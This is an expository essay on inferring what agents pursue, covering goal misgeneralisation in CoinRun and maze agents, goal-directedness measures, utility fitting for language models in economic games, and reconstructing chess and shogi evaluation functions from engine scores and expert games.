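In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it on 100,000 levels. The agent's only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, usually without collecting the coin.

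In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. For example, designers correctly rewarded one agent for reaching a coin, but its implicit objective seems to have been moving right.

### Why training play could not show the difference

Suppose an analyst compares two candidate rewards for the trained agent, one that gives 10 for touching the coin and one that gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, every possible sequence of moves scores the same under both, including those where the agent dies early and scores nothing. The two rewards therefore predict the same moves under any behavioural model, so the agent's recorded play does not change their relative odds. More levels of the same kind would not help, because they would vary the terrain and enemies but keep the coin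 at the right-hand end.

Moving the coin creates the second environment needed, in theory, to distinguish such rewards. The number of coins collected is still weak evidence of the agent's objective, because many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably collected most of its coins by accident.

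The agent's new goal might also have been to reach the tall wall at the end, rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, which supports "moving right" as the goal.

The results with the permeable wall also showed that a network's value estimates can be a bad guide to what it pursues. The training method trains an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate the value of each situation. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. An analyst who used these estimates as action values would have wrongly predicted that the agent stops at the wall. The same mismatch could occur in a chess network that has separate outputs for moves and values.

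Another of their experiments more closely resembles a chess player's supposed liking for material. An agent in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, and it earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. This alone would be weak evidence, because the agent's discount factor was 0.999 and a detour of 50 steps would reduce the value of its remaining reward by only about 5%. But the agent sometimes left chests unopened and spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, which is harder to explain if it was pursuing chests.

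A little variety in training greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. An analyst who knows that the training levels separated two goals therefore has some reason to expect the agent to pursue the rewarded one before watching it play.

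### Ranking the objects an agent pursues

CoinRun compares one pair of goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured preferences on a much larger scale. They trained agents in random eight-by-eight mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals, and one agent was trained on each. Brown and Young then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, which added 96 agents.

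The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects. Adding a colour and two shapes that had never been goals brought the total to 24 objects, which make 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

To summarise these results, they gave each object an Elo score V, as if the objects were chess players and the agent's choices were games between them:

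P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with the scale fixed by convention. The agent chooses the higher-scoring object 64% of the time when the scores differ by 100 points, and 91% of the time when they differ by 400. Reaching neither object is another option, with a score of zero, so the agent would usually leave an object with a negative score alone.

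The scores can fit well only if the agent's choices are consistent. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would have no consistent ranking. Brown and Young tested for consistency by dividing each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitting the scores to three groups and predicting the fourth. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of pairs, averaged over 298 agents comprising the 108 described above and 190 more that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Each stage of training had involved at most two objects, so training had not required the agents to rank all 24 consistently.

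Shape usually influenced the choices of Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in a maze where the goal was a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, their agent went to the gem 89% of the time. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on the particular colours and shapes. One of Brown and Young's agents, trained on a red diamond, also preferred red objects to diamonds.

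Preferences from the first training stage also persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Someone who knew only the latest training reward would have missed two of the agent's three main preferences.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The maze walls were also black, so an agent that seemed to avoid black objects may not have noticed them. A high score could also mean that the network's visual layers respond strongly to crosses, so "preference" here describes only what the agent chose, not why.

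The scores also fall well short of a reward function. They rank objects but assign no penalty to steps, so they don't show how far an agent would walk to reach a cross when a diamond was closer. An experimenter could measure this by placing the two objects at chosen distances. For a chess program, the equivalent would be measuring how much winning probability it gives up for a pawn, which can't be read from a ranking of pieces.

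### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also asked whether an agent's training history is enough to predict its preferences. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. A list φ records an object's colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each of the others.
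2. The object's value is v = φ · Sw, where w holds the agent's ten numbers and S is a table shared by all agents.
3. The agent reaches the object, when the alternative is nothing, with probability p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)).
4. Training on a goal gradually changes w to increase p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy of the outcome. The second term stops p from reaching 1.
5. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced.

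If training continues until nothing changes, the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and a success rate of 81%. On the way there, each feature f changes in value by

(1/τ − v) × K(f, goal) / K(goal, goal),

where v is the goal's value before training and K, computed from S, measures how much training on one set of features affects another. The first factor is how much the agent still has to learn, and the second is the share that goes to each feature.

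The table applies this rule with the published values of K, starting from zero for simplicity.

| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Cross | 0.97 | −0.20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An agent that has learned to pursue red diamonds already values a red cross at 0.60 because the cross is red. This leaves less to learn in the second stage, so crosses end up at 0.36 instead of 0.97. Diamonds keep nearly all their value because the second stage does little to make the agent unlearn it. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in the trained networks, where a feature common to both goals became stronger and the second goal's new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have.

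The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when the researchers ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The second figure is the fairer comparison with the 89.73% for Elo scores, which also concerned choices between two objects. However, Brown and Young calculated both of the model's percentages on the data they fitted it to, while the Elo figure comes from held-out pairs.

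For training histories not used to fit the model, Brown and Young report only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions and higher for worse ones. The model's divergence was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's own choices would lower it to 0.092. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, its divergence on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

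A version of the model that ignored the first stage scored 0.207 on unseen histories, so early training clearly mattered. A version that treated the two stages as simultaneous scored 0.155, almost as well as the full model, so the order of the stages explains little of the variation across all agents. Order can still matter a great deal when two goals share a feature.

All the agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm in one kind of maze, with one run for each training history. For someone analyzing a chess program, the results are mainly a reason to find out how it was trained. If its designers first rewarded captures and later only wins, the analyst should assign a higher prior probability to a lasting preference for material than the final reward alone would suggest.

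### Does any goal explain the play?

IRL always returns a reward, even for something that pursues nothing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A goal-directed agent chooses the best moves towards some goal, with occasional errors. A device follows a table of reactions, such as turning whenever it faces a wall. The method averages the probability of the observed moves over all the goals on a list, does the same over all the reaction tables, and uses Bayes' rule to compare the averages:

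P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

This gives the two explanations equal odds at the start. Orseau and colleagues tried it on paths through a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. In the table, a lower number means the path is more probable under that explanation.

| Path | −log P, device | −log P, agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
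| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if the goal may change | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92% probability) |

The straight path favours a goal by about 940 to 1, and even the clumsy route to a balloon is classified as goal-directed. The path that changes direction shows the need for caution, because its classification depends entirely on whether the analyst allowed for a change of goal. Similarly, a chess player who attacks until ahead and then plays for a draw might be classified as a device if the candidate goals were all fixed.

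Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to define goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment but its path is still better explained by a goal-directed agent than by a device. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route.

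These paths were scripted, however, and the researchers did not apply the test to their trained CoinRun agent. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The result for CoinRun would also depend on which devices the test allowed. A short reaction table such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" might explain the agent's play about as well as the goal of reaching the right-hand end.

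MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, records how much better a goal predicts the agent's actions than random choice does:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))].

Here π_β is the policy from maximum causal entropy IRL for that goal, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. Choosing the best β means that an agent can be goal-directed without being very competent.

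In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also chooses the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50. Random choice gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. If the analyst doesn't know the goal, the mouse's score is the highest score for any goal in a chosen set.

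### What a high score can show

A high score means that the goal predicts the actions much better than chance would, so the agent's success is unlikely to be an accident. Other goals may fit equally well, though. On the CoinRun training levels, the coin and the right-hand end would receive identical scores. The score also does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too, although the sign of the fitted β would reveal the difference.

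The difficulty of the task also affects the score. MacDermott and colleagues studied agents that played optimally on a small grid with a cliff, and enlarged the target area from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell because more policies did well on it by chance. The score for the best goal in a flexible set stayed high because the agents always went to the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal explained this better than the true reward did. The best-scoring goal therefore differed from the one the agents were built to pursue.

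An agent's intermediate aims can also look like its final goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through some earlier state, the agent scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. In chess, a player's first ten moves affect the result only through the position they lead to, so a player who cares only about winning will appear at least as committed to reaching certain positions after ten moves as to winning.

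Allowing too many possible goals makes the score meaningless. If they include Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for whatever moves the player makes, any deterministic agent gets the maximum score. Conversely, a low score may only mean that the analyst left out the goal the agent was pursuing. An analyst of a chess program could reduce these problems by scoring a short list of goals, such as winning and capturing material, in positions where the best move depends on the goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that genuine goals may be the ones that keep predicting behaviour when the environment changes, as moving right did in CoinRun.

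### Language models in economic games

A language model playing an economic game has no stated objective unless the prompt gives it one, but researchers can still fit a utility function to its choices. Language models' answers to simple questions tend to be consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies, and a single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

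Consistent answers do not guarantee that the same preferences guide play. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games with a scripted partner, involving contributions to a public good, the prevention of a collective loss and the use of a shared resource. The researchers fitted the utility

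U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y| + gE,

where X is the model's own payoff, Y the partner's and E an environmental outcome. The weight a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. At the same time, they estimated how noisy the choices were, how much the model discounted the future, and how often it considered only the current round, repeated its last action or chose at random. Without these terms, short-sighted play could look like selfishness.

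For example, suppose each token contributed to a public good costs the giver 0.6 and earns the partner 0.8. If nothing else matters, contributing is worthwhile when 0.8a > 0.6(1 − a), which means a is above 0.43. A player therefore contributes everything at a = 0.5 and nothing at a = 0.

When the prompt did not tell the models what to value, the fitted *a* was close to zero in all three games. In a standard set of one-off choices about dividing money and helping the environment, the same models had an *a* of about one half. Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted.

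The method can detect concern for the partner when it is present. The average fitted a in the games was 0.05 when the models were prompted to care only about their own payoff and 0.93 when they were prompted to care only about the partner's. One remaining explanation for the low uninstructed values is that the models were told the partner's fixed rule and so treated the partner as a program whose earnings did not matter. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game, so their results don't show whether the fitted a would change if the games were described differently.

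Other work suggests that such weights can change with how the problem is described. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave language models sums to divide in *What Do LLMs Want?* and found that most models favoured equal splits. They fitted the Fehr–Schmidt utility function, in which a player dislikes having either more or less than the other, and estimated a stronger aversion to inequality than humans typically show. But prompts that hid the social context moved the models towards maximising their own payoff. Hiding that context changed the problem as well as the wording, since a model that no longer sees another person in the problem has less reason to share. A stricter test would keep the other person and change only the phrasing.

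For a player who is ahead, the Fehr–Schmidt utility is (1 − k)X + kY, so the "guilt" parameter k is the weight on the other player's payoff. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a value of about 0.54 for a Gemma model in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. A player with k above one half gains utility by sharing until the payoffs are equal. But a proposer who cared only about money would also make generous offers if it expected low ones to be refused, so the analyst needs to know what the model expected.

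The inferred preferences also depend on the form of the utility function. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of human choices, points out that if a utility function has no separate term for altruism, the fit attributes concern for others to a dislike of inequality. The Fehr–Schmidt function has no such term. Abels and colleagues included terms for both altruism and inequality, and when the prompt gave no instructions, the fitted weight on inequality was near zero in both the games and the one-off choices. This does not refute the finding of Cook and colleagues, who used different models and tasks. Offering agents a choice between 5 each and 5 for themselves with 8 for the other player would help distinguish the two motives, because an altruist would take the second option and an agent that only disliked inequality would take the first.

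## Reconstructing evaluation functions from engine scores and game records

Chess programmers were fitting evaluation functions to experts' moves by the early 1980s, well before Ng and Russell defined IRL. An evaluation function is often a weighted sum of features of the position, such as the difference in rooks or the number of doubled pawns. The programmer looks for weights that give the expert's move the highest score, much as an IRL analyst does with the weights of a reward function.

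Most of these programmers wanted stronger engines, so they judged the weights by match results and rarely needed to interpret them. A bonus for having both bishops may only reflect a belief that two bishops help to win. In IRL terms, the evaluation function approximates the action value Q, not the reward. A fitted evaluation could match every move a player makes without showing whether the player cares about anything besides the result.

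### Copying an engine from its scores

An engine's evaluation function is easiest to copy when the engine prints its scores. In *Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization*, David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2008) tried to reproduce the scores of Falcon, a grandmaster-level chess program whose evaluation function had more than 100 parameters. They used Maestro, a weaker program that searched in the same way but had fewer than 40 parameters. They gave all of Maestro's parameters random starting values and tuned them using only Falcon's scores.

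They took one position from each of 10,000 grandmaster games and set half of them aside for testing. Falcon searched every position two plies deep and gave it a score. A genetic algorithm then looked for parameters that produced similar scores:

1. It creates 1,000 random candidates, each a complete set of parameters written as a string of 230 bits.
2. It draws 1,000 training positions and computes each candidate's average error, meaning how far its scores are from Falcon's.
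3. It splices together the strings of existing candidates to make new ones, favouring those with small errors, and occasionally flips a bit.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 300 generations.

The best candidate's average error fell from over 130 centipawns in the first few generations to 28 at the end, and was 30 on the test positions. The run took less than eight minutes. The recovered values included 83 for a pawn, 322 for a knight, 323 for a bishop, 478 for a rook and 954 for a queen, with a bonus of 44 for having both bishops.

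Engine scores are unusually informative. If Falcon had used a weighted sum of the same features as Maestro, without any search, each score would have given one linear equation in the weights, and 35 independent positions would have determined all 35 of Maestro's parameters. But a feature's weight can't be inferred if the feature is zero in every position, and material is usually level in grandmaster games. David and colleagues therefore treated every position as if it were White's turn, which made unequal material more likely.

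Falcon's extra parameters can distort the weights that Maestro learns. Suppose Falcon gave 20 centipawns for a feature that Maestro lacked, and that this feature usually appeared together with a pair of bishops. Maestro's bonus for the bishops would then include part of the 20. David and colleagues treated Falcon's weights as unknown and compared only the scores, so they showed that Maestro gave similar scores but not that it had recovered Falcon's weights.

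*Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (David, Koppel and Netanyahu, 2017), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the copy also played slightly better than Falcon, beating it by 544.5 points to 455.5 over 1,000 games. David, Koppel and Netanyahu suggest two reasons. The copy's function had fewer parameters and took less time to compute, so the copy could search more positions. Its evaluation also reflected some of what Falcon's search found, because Falcon's scores came from a two-ply search. If the second reason is right, the copy's weights reflect more than Falcon's static evaluation.

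### Copying grandmasters from their moves

Records of human games don't usually include evaluation scores. *Simulating Human Grandmasters* (David, van den Herik and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment, first published in 2009, that gave a genetic algorithm only the moves grandmasters had played. The evaluation function again had 35 parameters, with the pawn fixed at 100 to set the scale. The experiment used 10,000 positions from different games, each won by the side to move. For each candidate function, the algorithm searched one ply ahead and selected the move with the highest evaluation. It favoured candidates that matched more of the grandmasters' moves.

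The best candidate matched 32.4% of the 5,000 training moves and 30.7% of the 5,000 test moves. Combined with a full search, its evaluation function played level with Crafty, an established engine, scoring 254.5 to 245.5.

A move is much weaker evidence than a score because it gives an inequality instead of an equation. Suppose a grandmaster gives up one pawn to keep both bishops but refuses to give up two pawns in an otherwise similar position. If the grandmaster's evaluation explains both choices, the bishop pair is worth somewhere between 100 and 200 centipawns. An engine's scores could narrow this range to a single number.

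David and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times on the grandmasters' games, with new random starting values each time. The ten resulting programs were about equally strong, but their weights differed and so, to some extent, did their playing styles. Many sets of weights may explain the moves equally well, or the algorithm may have got stuck at a different imperfect answer in each run. Comparing how many moves each program matched would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, an analyst who ran the algorithm only once could have mistaken an effect of the random starting values for a feature of grandmaster play.

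They also tried training on one grandmaster's games at a time, hoping to reproduce individual styles. Preliminary tests showed no benefit, and they concluded that a one-ply search can capture only a general grandmaster style. A player who likes slow attacks, for example, may spend several moves preparing one, and a program that looks one ply ahead can represent this only if some feature rewards the preparation. The same games produced programs with different styles, while games by different grandmasters produced no recognisable difference, which is the reverse of what an analyst studying preferences would need.

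### Do grandmasters undervalue pawns?

In a later version of the experiment, *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs* (2017), David, van den Herik and colleagues did interpret the weights as evidence of taste. They averaged the weights from ten runs. The table shows these averages and the weights of the Falcon copy in pawns.

| Feature | Usual textbook value | Fitted to Falcon's scores | Fitted to grandmasters' moves |
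|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Queen | 9 | 11.5 | 17.1 |
| Owning both bishops | – | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Penalty for a doubled pawn | – | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A pawn was worth only about half its usual value relative to the other pieces. David and colleagues take this as a sign that the program had adopted the grandmasters' "less materialistic" style, and they report that the final program often sacrificed pawns for positional advantages.

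The one-ply search could also explain the low fitted value of pawns, even if grandmasters valued them in the ordinary way. Capturing a defended pawn with a knight usually loses the knight, so grandmasters avoid it. A program that searches only one ply counts the captured pawn but not the recapture, so it can match the grandmasters' choice only by giving the pawn a low value relative to the features that favour other moves. Capturing an available queen is rarely a mistake, so this effect lowers the queen's value less.

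The choice of positions may have added to the effect. Every position came from the eventual winner's side, so the data included pawn sacrifices by players who won but not by players who lost. Averaging the ten programs' weights is a further difficulty, because if the programs matched different moves, the average could match fewer than any of the ten. Any move that all ten matched would still be matched, since weights that satisfy a linear inequality still satisfy it when averaged.

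### Minimax tree optimisation

Looking further ahead than one ply makes the fitting harder, because the search itself depends on the weights. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, solved this problem for shogi on a very large scale. Their method, minimax tree optimisation, extends comparison training, which Tesauro introduced in 2001 and used to adjust fewer than two hundred weights. Both methods compare the expert's move with each legal alternative after a search. Minimax tree optimisation repeats three steps:

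1. For every legal move in every training position, it searches ahead and finds the position at the end of the expected line, where both sides play their best moves according to the current weights.
2. It compares the evaluation at the end of the expert's line with the evaluation at the end of each other line, and works out which direction to change each weight so that the expert's move does better.
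3. It changes each weight by one small fixed step in that direction.

The search in the first step takes most of the time, so Hoki and Kaneko repeated the other two steps 32 times before searching again. The main part of the quantity they minimise is

J(w) = Σ Σ T(s(p, d) − s(p, m)), with T(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(ax)).

Here d is the expert's move in position p, m is another legal move, and s is the search's score for a move. The sums run over all positions and all alternatives. Hoki and Kaneko set a to 0.0273. Each comparison then adds 0.06 to the total if the expert's move scores 100 points higher than the alternative, 0.5 if the two score the same, and 0.94 if it scores 100 points lower.

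This is close to the Boltzmann-rational model. T is exactly the probability that a Boltzmann-rational player with β = a would choose m if m and d were the only moves available. The methods differ mainly in how they treat blunders. If an expert plays a move that scores 1,000 points below an alternative, that comparison adds almost exactly 1 to J, whereas it would add about 27 to the negative log-likelihood in a maximum-likelihood fit of the same choice. A few bad moves therefore influence the weights much less in minimax tree optimisation than in a maximum-likelihood fit.

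J alone does not determine the scale of the weights, because larger weights widen the margin of each correct comparison. When Hoki and Kaneko tried comparison training, the piece values eventually kept growing while their ratios stayed the same. They prevented this in their own method by requiring the values of the 13 piece types to add up to 6,500. They also penalized the size of all other weights.

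### Forty million weights

The largest evaluation function had more than 44 million weights for the placement of a king and two other pieces, plus about 2.5 million simpler ones. The training data contained about 4.5 million moves from 47,566 games, most of them played by professionals. After 200 iterations, which took about a week, the program's preferred move matched the expert's in 37% of test positions.

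There are about ten times as many weights as recorded moves, so the result relies heavily on the penalty, which set 96.3% of the weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, agreement on the training games kept improving, but agreement on the test games began to fall after about 50 iterations. A zero weight often means that the pattern was too rare to justify any other value, so it isn't evidence that the experts were indifferent to it.

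Minimax tree optimisation raised a program's win rate against a reference program from 11.2% to 59.4%, using only piece values and the placement of a king and one other piece as features. With the same features, comparison training never achieved a win rate above 19.5%. Adding weights for the placement of a king and two other pieces produced a program that won about 80% of its games against the version without them. Bonanza, which used the method, won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2013.

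But the results also show that moves can determine weights only loosely. In the largest fit, agreement with the test games settled after about 100 iterations, while the weights were still changing. To examine this more closely, Hoki and Kaneko fitted only the 13 piece values, starting from 444 random points. Most runs settled within 50 iterations, but at several different solutions.

The similarity of these solutions was measured by the cosine of the angle between each set of piece values and the best one. All the cosines were between 0.925 and 1, but this measure depends mostly on the most valuable pieces. Doubling the value of a pawn in one typical set, from 118 to 236, still gives a cosine of 0.998 with the original, so a solution with a high cosine can be wrong by a factor of two about how much the experts valued pawns.

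The moves also constrain the values of some pieces much more than others. Changing the pawn's value by 500 points altered the average of J by about 0.04, while the same change for a promoted lance, a minor piece, altered it by only 0.0004. Almost any value for the promoted lance would fit the games about equally well, so an analyst should report a wide range for it.

The fit also depends on whose games are used. Hoki and Kaneko trained other versions on fast amateur games, and these won between 33% and 43% of their games against the version trained on expert games. Versions trained on stronger amateurs generally did better. Amateurs may judge positions differently from professionals, or they may simply make more mistakes, and match results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

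### How the weights depend on search depth

Suppose an enemy pawn attacks an expert's rook, and the expert moves the rook to safety. A program that searches one ply ahead stops before the capture, so to match the expert it needs a feature such as "rook attacked by a pawn" with a penalty of several hundred centipawns. A program that searches two plies ahead includes the capture, so it can match the move without that penalty. The same games therefore support two very different weights for the feature. Someone who read the one-ply weights as preferences would wrongly conclude that the expert strongly dislikes having a rook attacked.

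Most of Hoki and Kaneko's fits used a one-ply search followed by a quiescence search, which continues through captures until the position is calm. This search would find the pawn's capture of the rook, but not a slower threat. They repeated the fit of the 13 piece values with a two-ply search, from 78 random starting points, and the resulting programs were 58 Elo points stronger on average. In a direct match with equal thinking time, the best values from the one-ply fit scored 43.6% against the best from the two-ply fit.

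The search depth used in fitting changed the piece values enough to affect the results of games. Hoki and Kaneko compared the two sets by playing strength rather than by individual weights, so their comparison doesn't show which pieces gained or lost value. Strength is also an insensitive measure, since their largest evaluation function was fitted with the shallow search but still worked well when the program searched up to eight plies in play.

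An analyst interested in preferences could fit evaluation weights to the same games at several search depths and list the weights that stay the same. If a penalty vanishes at greater depth, it was probably approximating consequences that deeper search finds directly. A penalty that persists at every depth is more likely to reflect a preference, although it may still be only a belief about what wins.

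### Engines with a documented preference

Some engines have documented preferences beyond winning, which could provide the known answers that human game records lack. KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing itself, is one example. In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, and the margin normally doesn't matter. Programs that learn only from wins and losses often give away points in endgames they are already winning. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, made KataGo care about the margin too, so that it would be more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. Its utility for finishing x points ahead is

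U(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b),

where sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin KataGo expects when it begins its search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards.

With c = 0.4 and b = 19 (a full-size board), finishing 10 points above the expected margin adds 0.12 to the utility. Ignoring uncertainty about the margin, a 6-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning would add the same amount. The added term levels off for large margins and never exceeds 0.4.

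KataGo resets x₀ before every search, so its utility is not a fixed function of the final score. Suppose its expected winning margin is 5 points. Winning by 35 points instead of 25 is then worth about 2.5 percentage points of winning chance. If the expected margin later rises to 25 points, the same improvement is worth about 6 percentage points. A single fixed reward for the final score would therefore be the wrong kind of function, even if it were fitted to unlimited games.

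The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) has a simpler setting, the draw score. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, this score is normally 0 on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. Setting it to −1 makes a draw as bad as a loss for White and as good as a win for Black. On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier, this lowers White's draw value from 0.5 to 0 and raises Black's from 0.5 to 1.

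Lc0's contempt setting can produce similar play for a different reason. It specifies an assumed Elo advantage for one side, which the engine uses to adjust its predicted chances of a win, draw or loss. Because the value of each result stays the same, contempt represents a belief about the players' relative strength rather than a preference about draws.

An analyst who knew only the moves could easily confuse the two. In the earlier example, a sharp move (50% wins, 10% draws) and a quiet one (20% wins, 70% draws) were equally good at a draw value of 0.5. Suppose contempt raises the predicted wins to 56% and 22% without changing the draws. The sharp move now scores 0.61 and the quiet one 0.57. An analyst who used the original probabilities would need a draw value of 0.43 to explain the same difference, and would wrongly conclude that the engine counts a draw as less than half a win.

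### Using these settings as a test

A test could use these settings in four steps:

1. The experimenter chooses several draw scores, and separately several levels of contempt, and keeps them secret.
2. The engine plays from the same set of positions under each setting, with the same search budget.
3. The analyst receives the moves, and win, draw and loss estimates from an independent source, and infers the draw value.
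4. The experimenter compares the answers with the settings.

A good method would recover the different draw scores and report an unchanged draw value when only the contempt varied. For the second part, the analyst would probably need more than the moves, such as the engine's predicted chances of each result, which Lc0 can display. A similar test of KataGo could vary c. The most useful positions would be those where the safest move wins by fewer points, because the two aims conflict there.

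The experimenter would first have to check that each setting works as documented. Lc0 (2023), the project's announcement of the new contempt feature, warns that contempt does not affect the part of the network that suggests moves. It recommends searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended result, so a short search could hide the setting's effect. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) reports that a bug had been reducing the contempt of networks that naturally predict more draws, so their play did not reflect the documented setting.

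KataGo's network learned to suggest moves from searches that used the score term, so turning the term off during play might not remove its effect on those suggestions. A clean comparison would need a second network trained with c = 0. Lc0's default settings also include a small bonus for shorter wins when the engine is well ahead, which the experimenter would have to turn off or tell the analyst about.

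Neither Wu nor the Lc0 project reports trying to recover these settings from moves. The closest evidence is a remark in Lc0's announcement that the original draw score, introduced in 2020, had little effect on the engine's choice of openings. An analyst who studied only those openings could have inferred an ordinary draw value of one half, regardless of the setting.

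## Estimating playing style from human games

Two chess players who win equally often may still play differently. When an attacking move and a quiet move are equally good, one may tend to attack and the other to play quietly. This is a difference in style if it lasts from game to game and appears when both players face similar positions. Similar positions are needed because some openings lead to positions that call for attack, so a player who chooses those openings will attack often even without preferring to.

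Someone may play quietly because they prefer to, but also out of habit, because they memorised a quiet opening, or because they can't calculate the attack. The Boltzmann-rational model helps to rule out lower accuracy as an explanation, because it predicts that a player will choose each of two equally good moves half the time, whatever their β. Suppose a player chooses the attacking move in 70% of positions where a quiet move is equally good. With β = 10 and a win worth 1, the model can explain this by a bonus for attacking of log(0.7/0.3)/10 ≈ 0.085, equivalent to 8.5 percentage points of winning chance. But a player who cares only about winning and overestimates their attacks by 8.5 points would play the same way.

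### Attack and defence in shogi

Strong shogi programs learn their evaluation functions from large collections of expert games, but only some of those games show any particular style. Omori and Kaneko (2016), in *Learning of Evaluation Functions to Realize Playing Styles in Shogi*, dealt with this shortage in three steps:

1. They classified the moves in the game records by style, such as attack or defence.
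2. They trained an evaluation function on all the records, to make it as strong as possible.
3. They carefully adjusted its weights to agree more often with moves of the intended style.

They then played the adjusted programs against the original. The adjusted programs made significantly more or fewer defensive moves, depending on the records used to adjust them, and won almost 50% of their games. A companion article, *A Study in Machine Learning from Game Records for Players' Styles in Shogi* (2016), describes a version trained on games selected from players with the intended style. Its moves also changed as intended, but it won only about 40% of its games against the original program, a deficit of about 70 Elo points.

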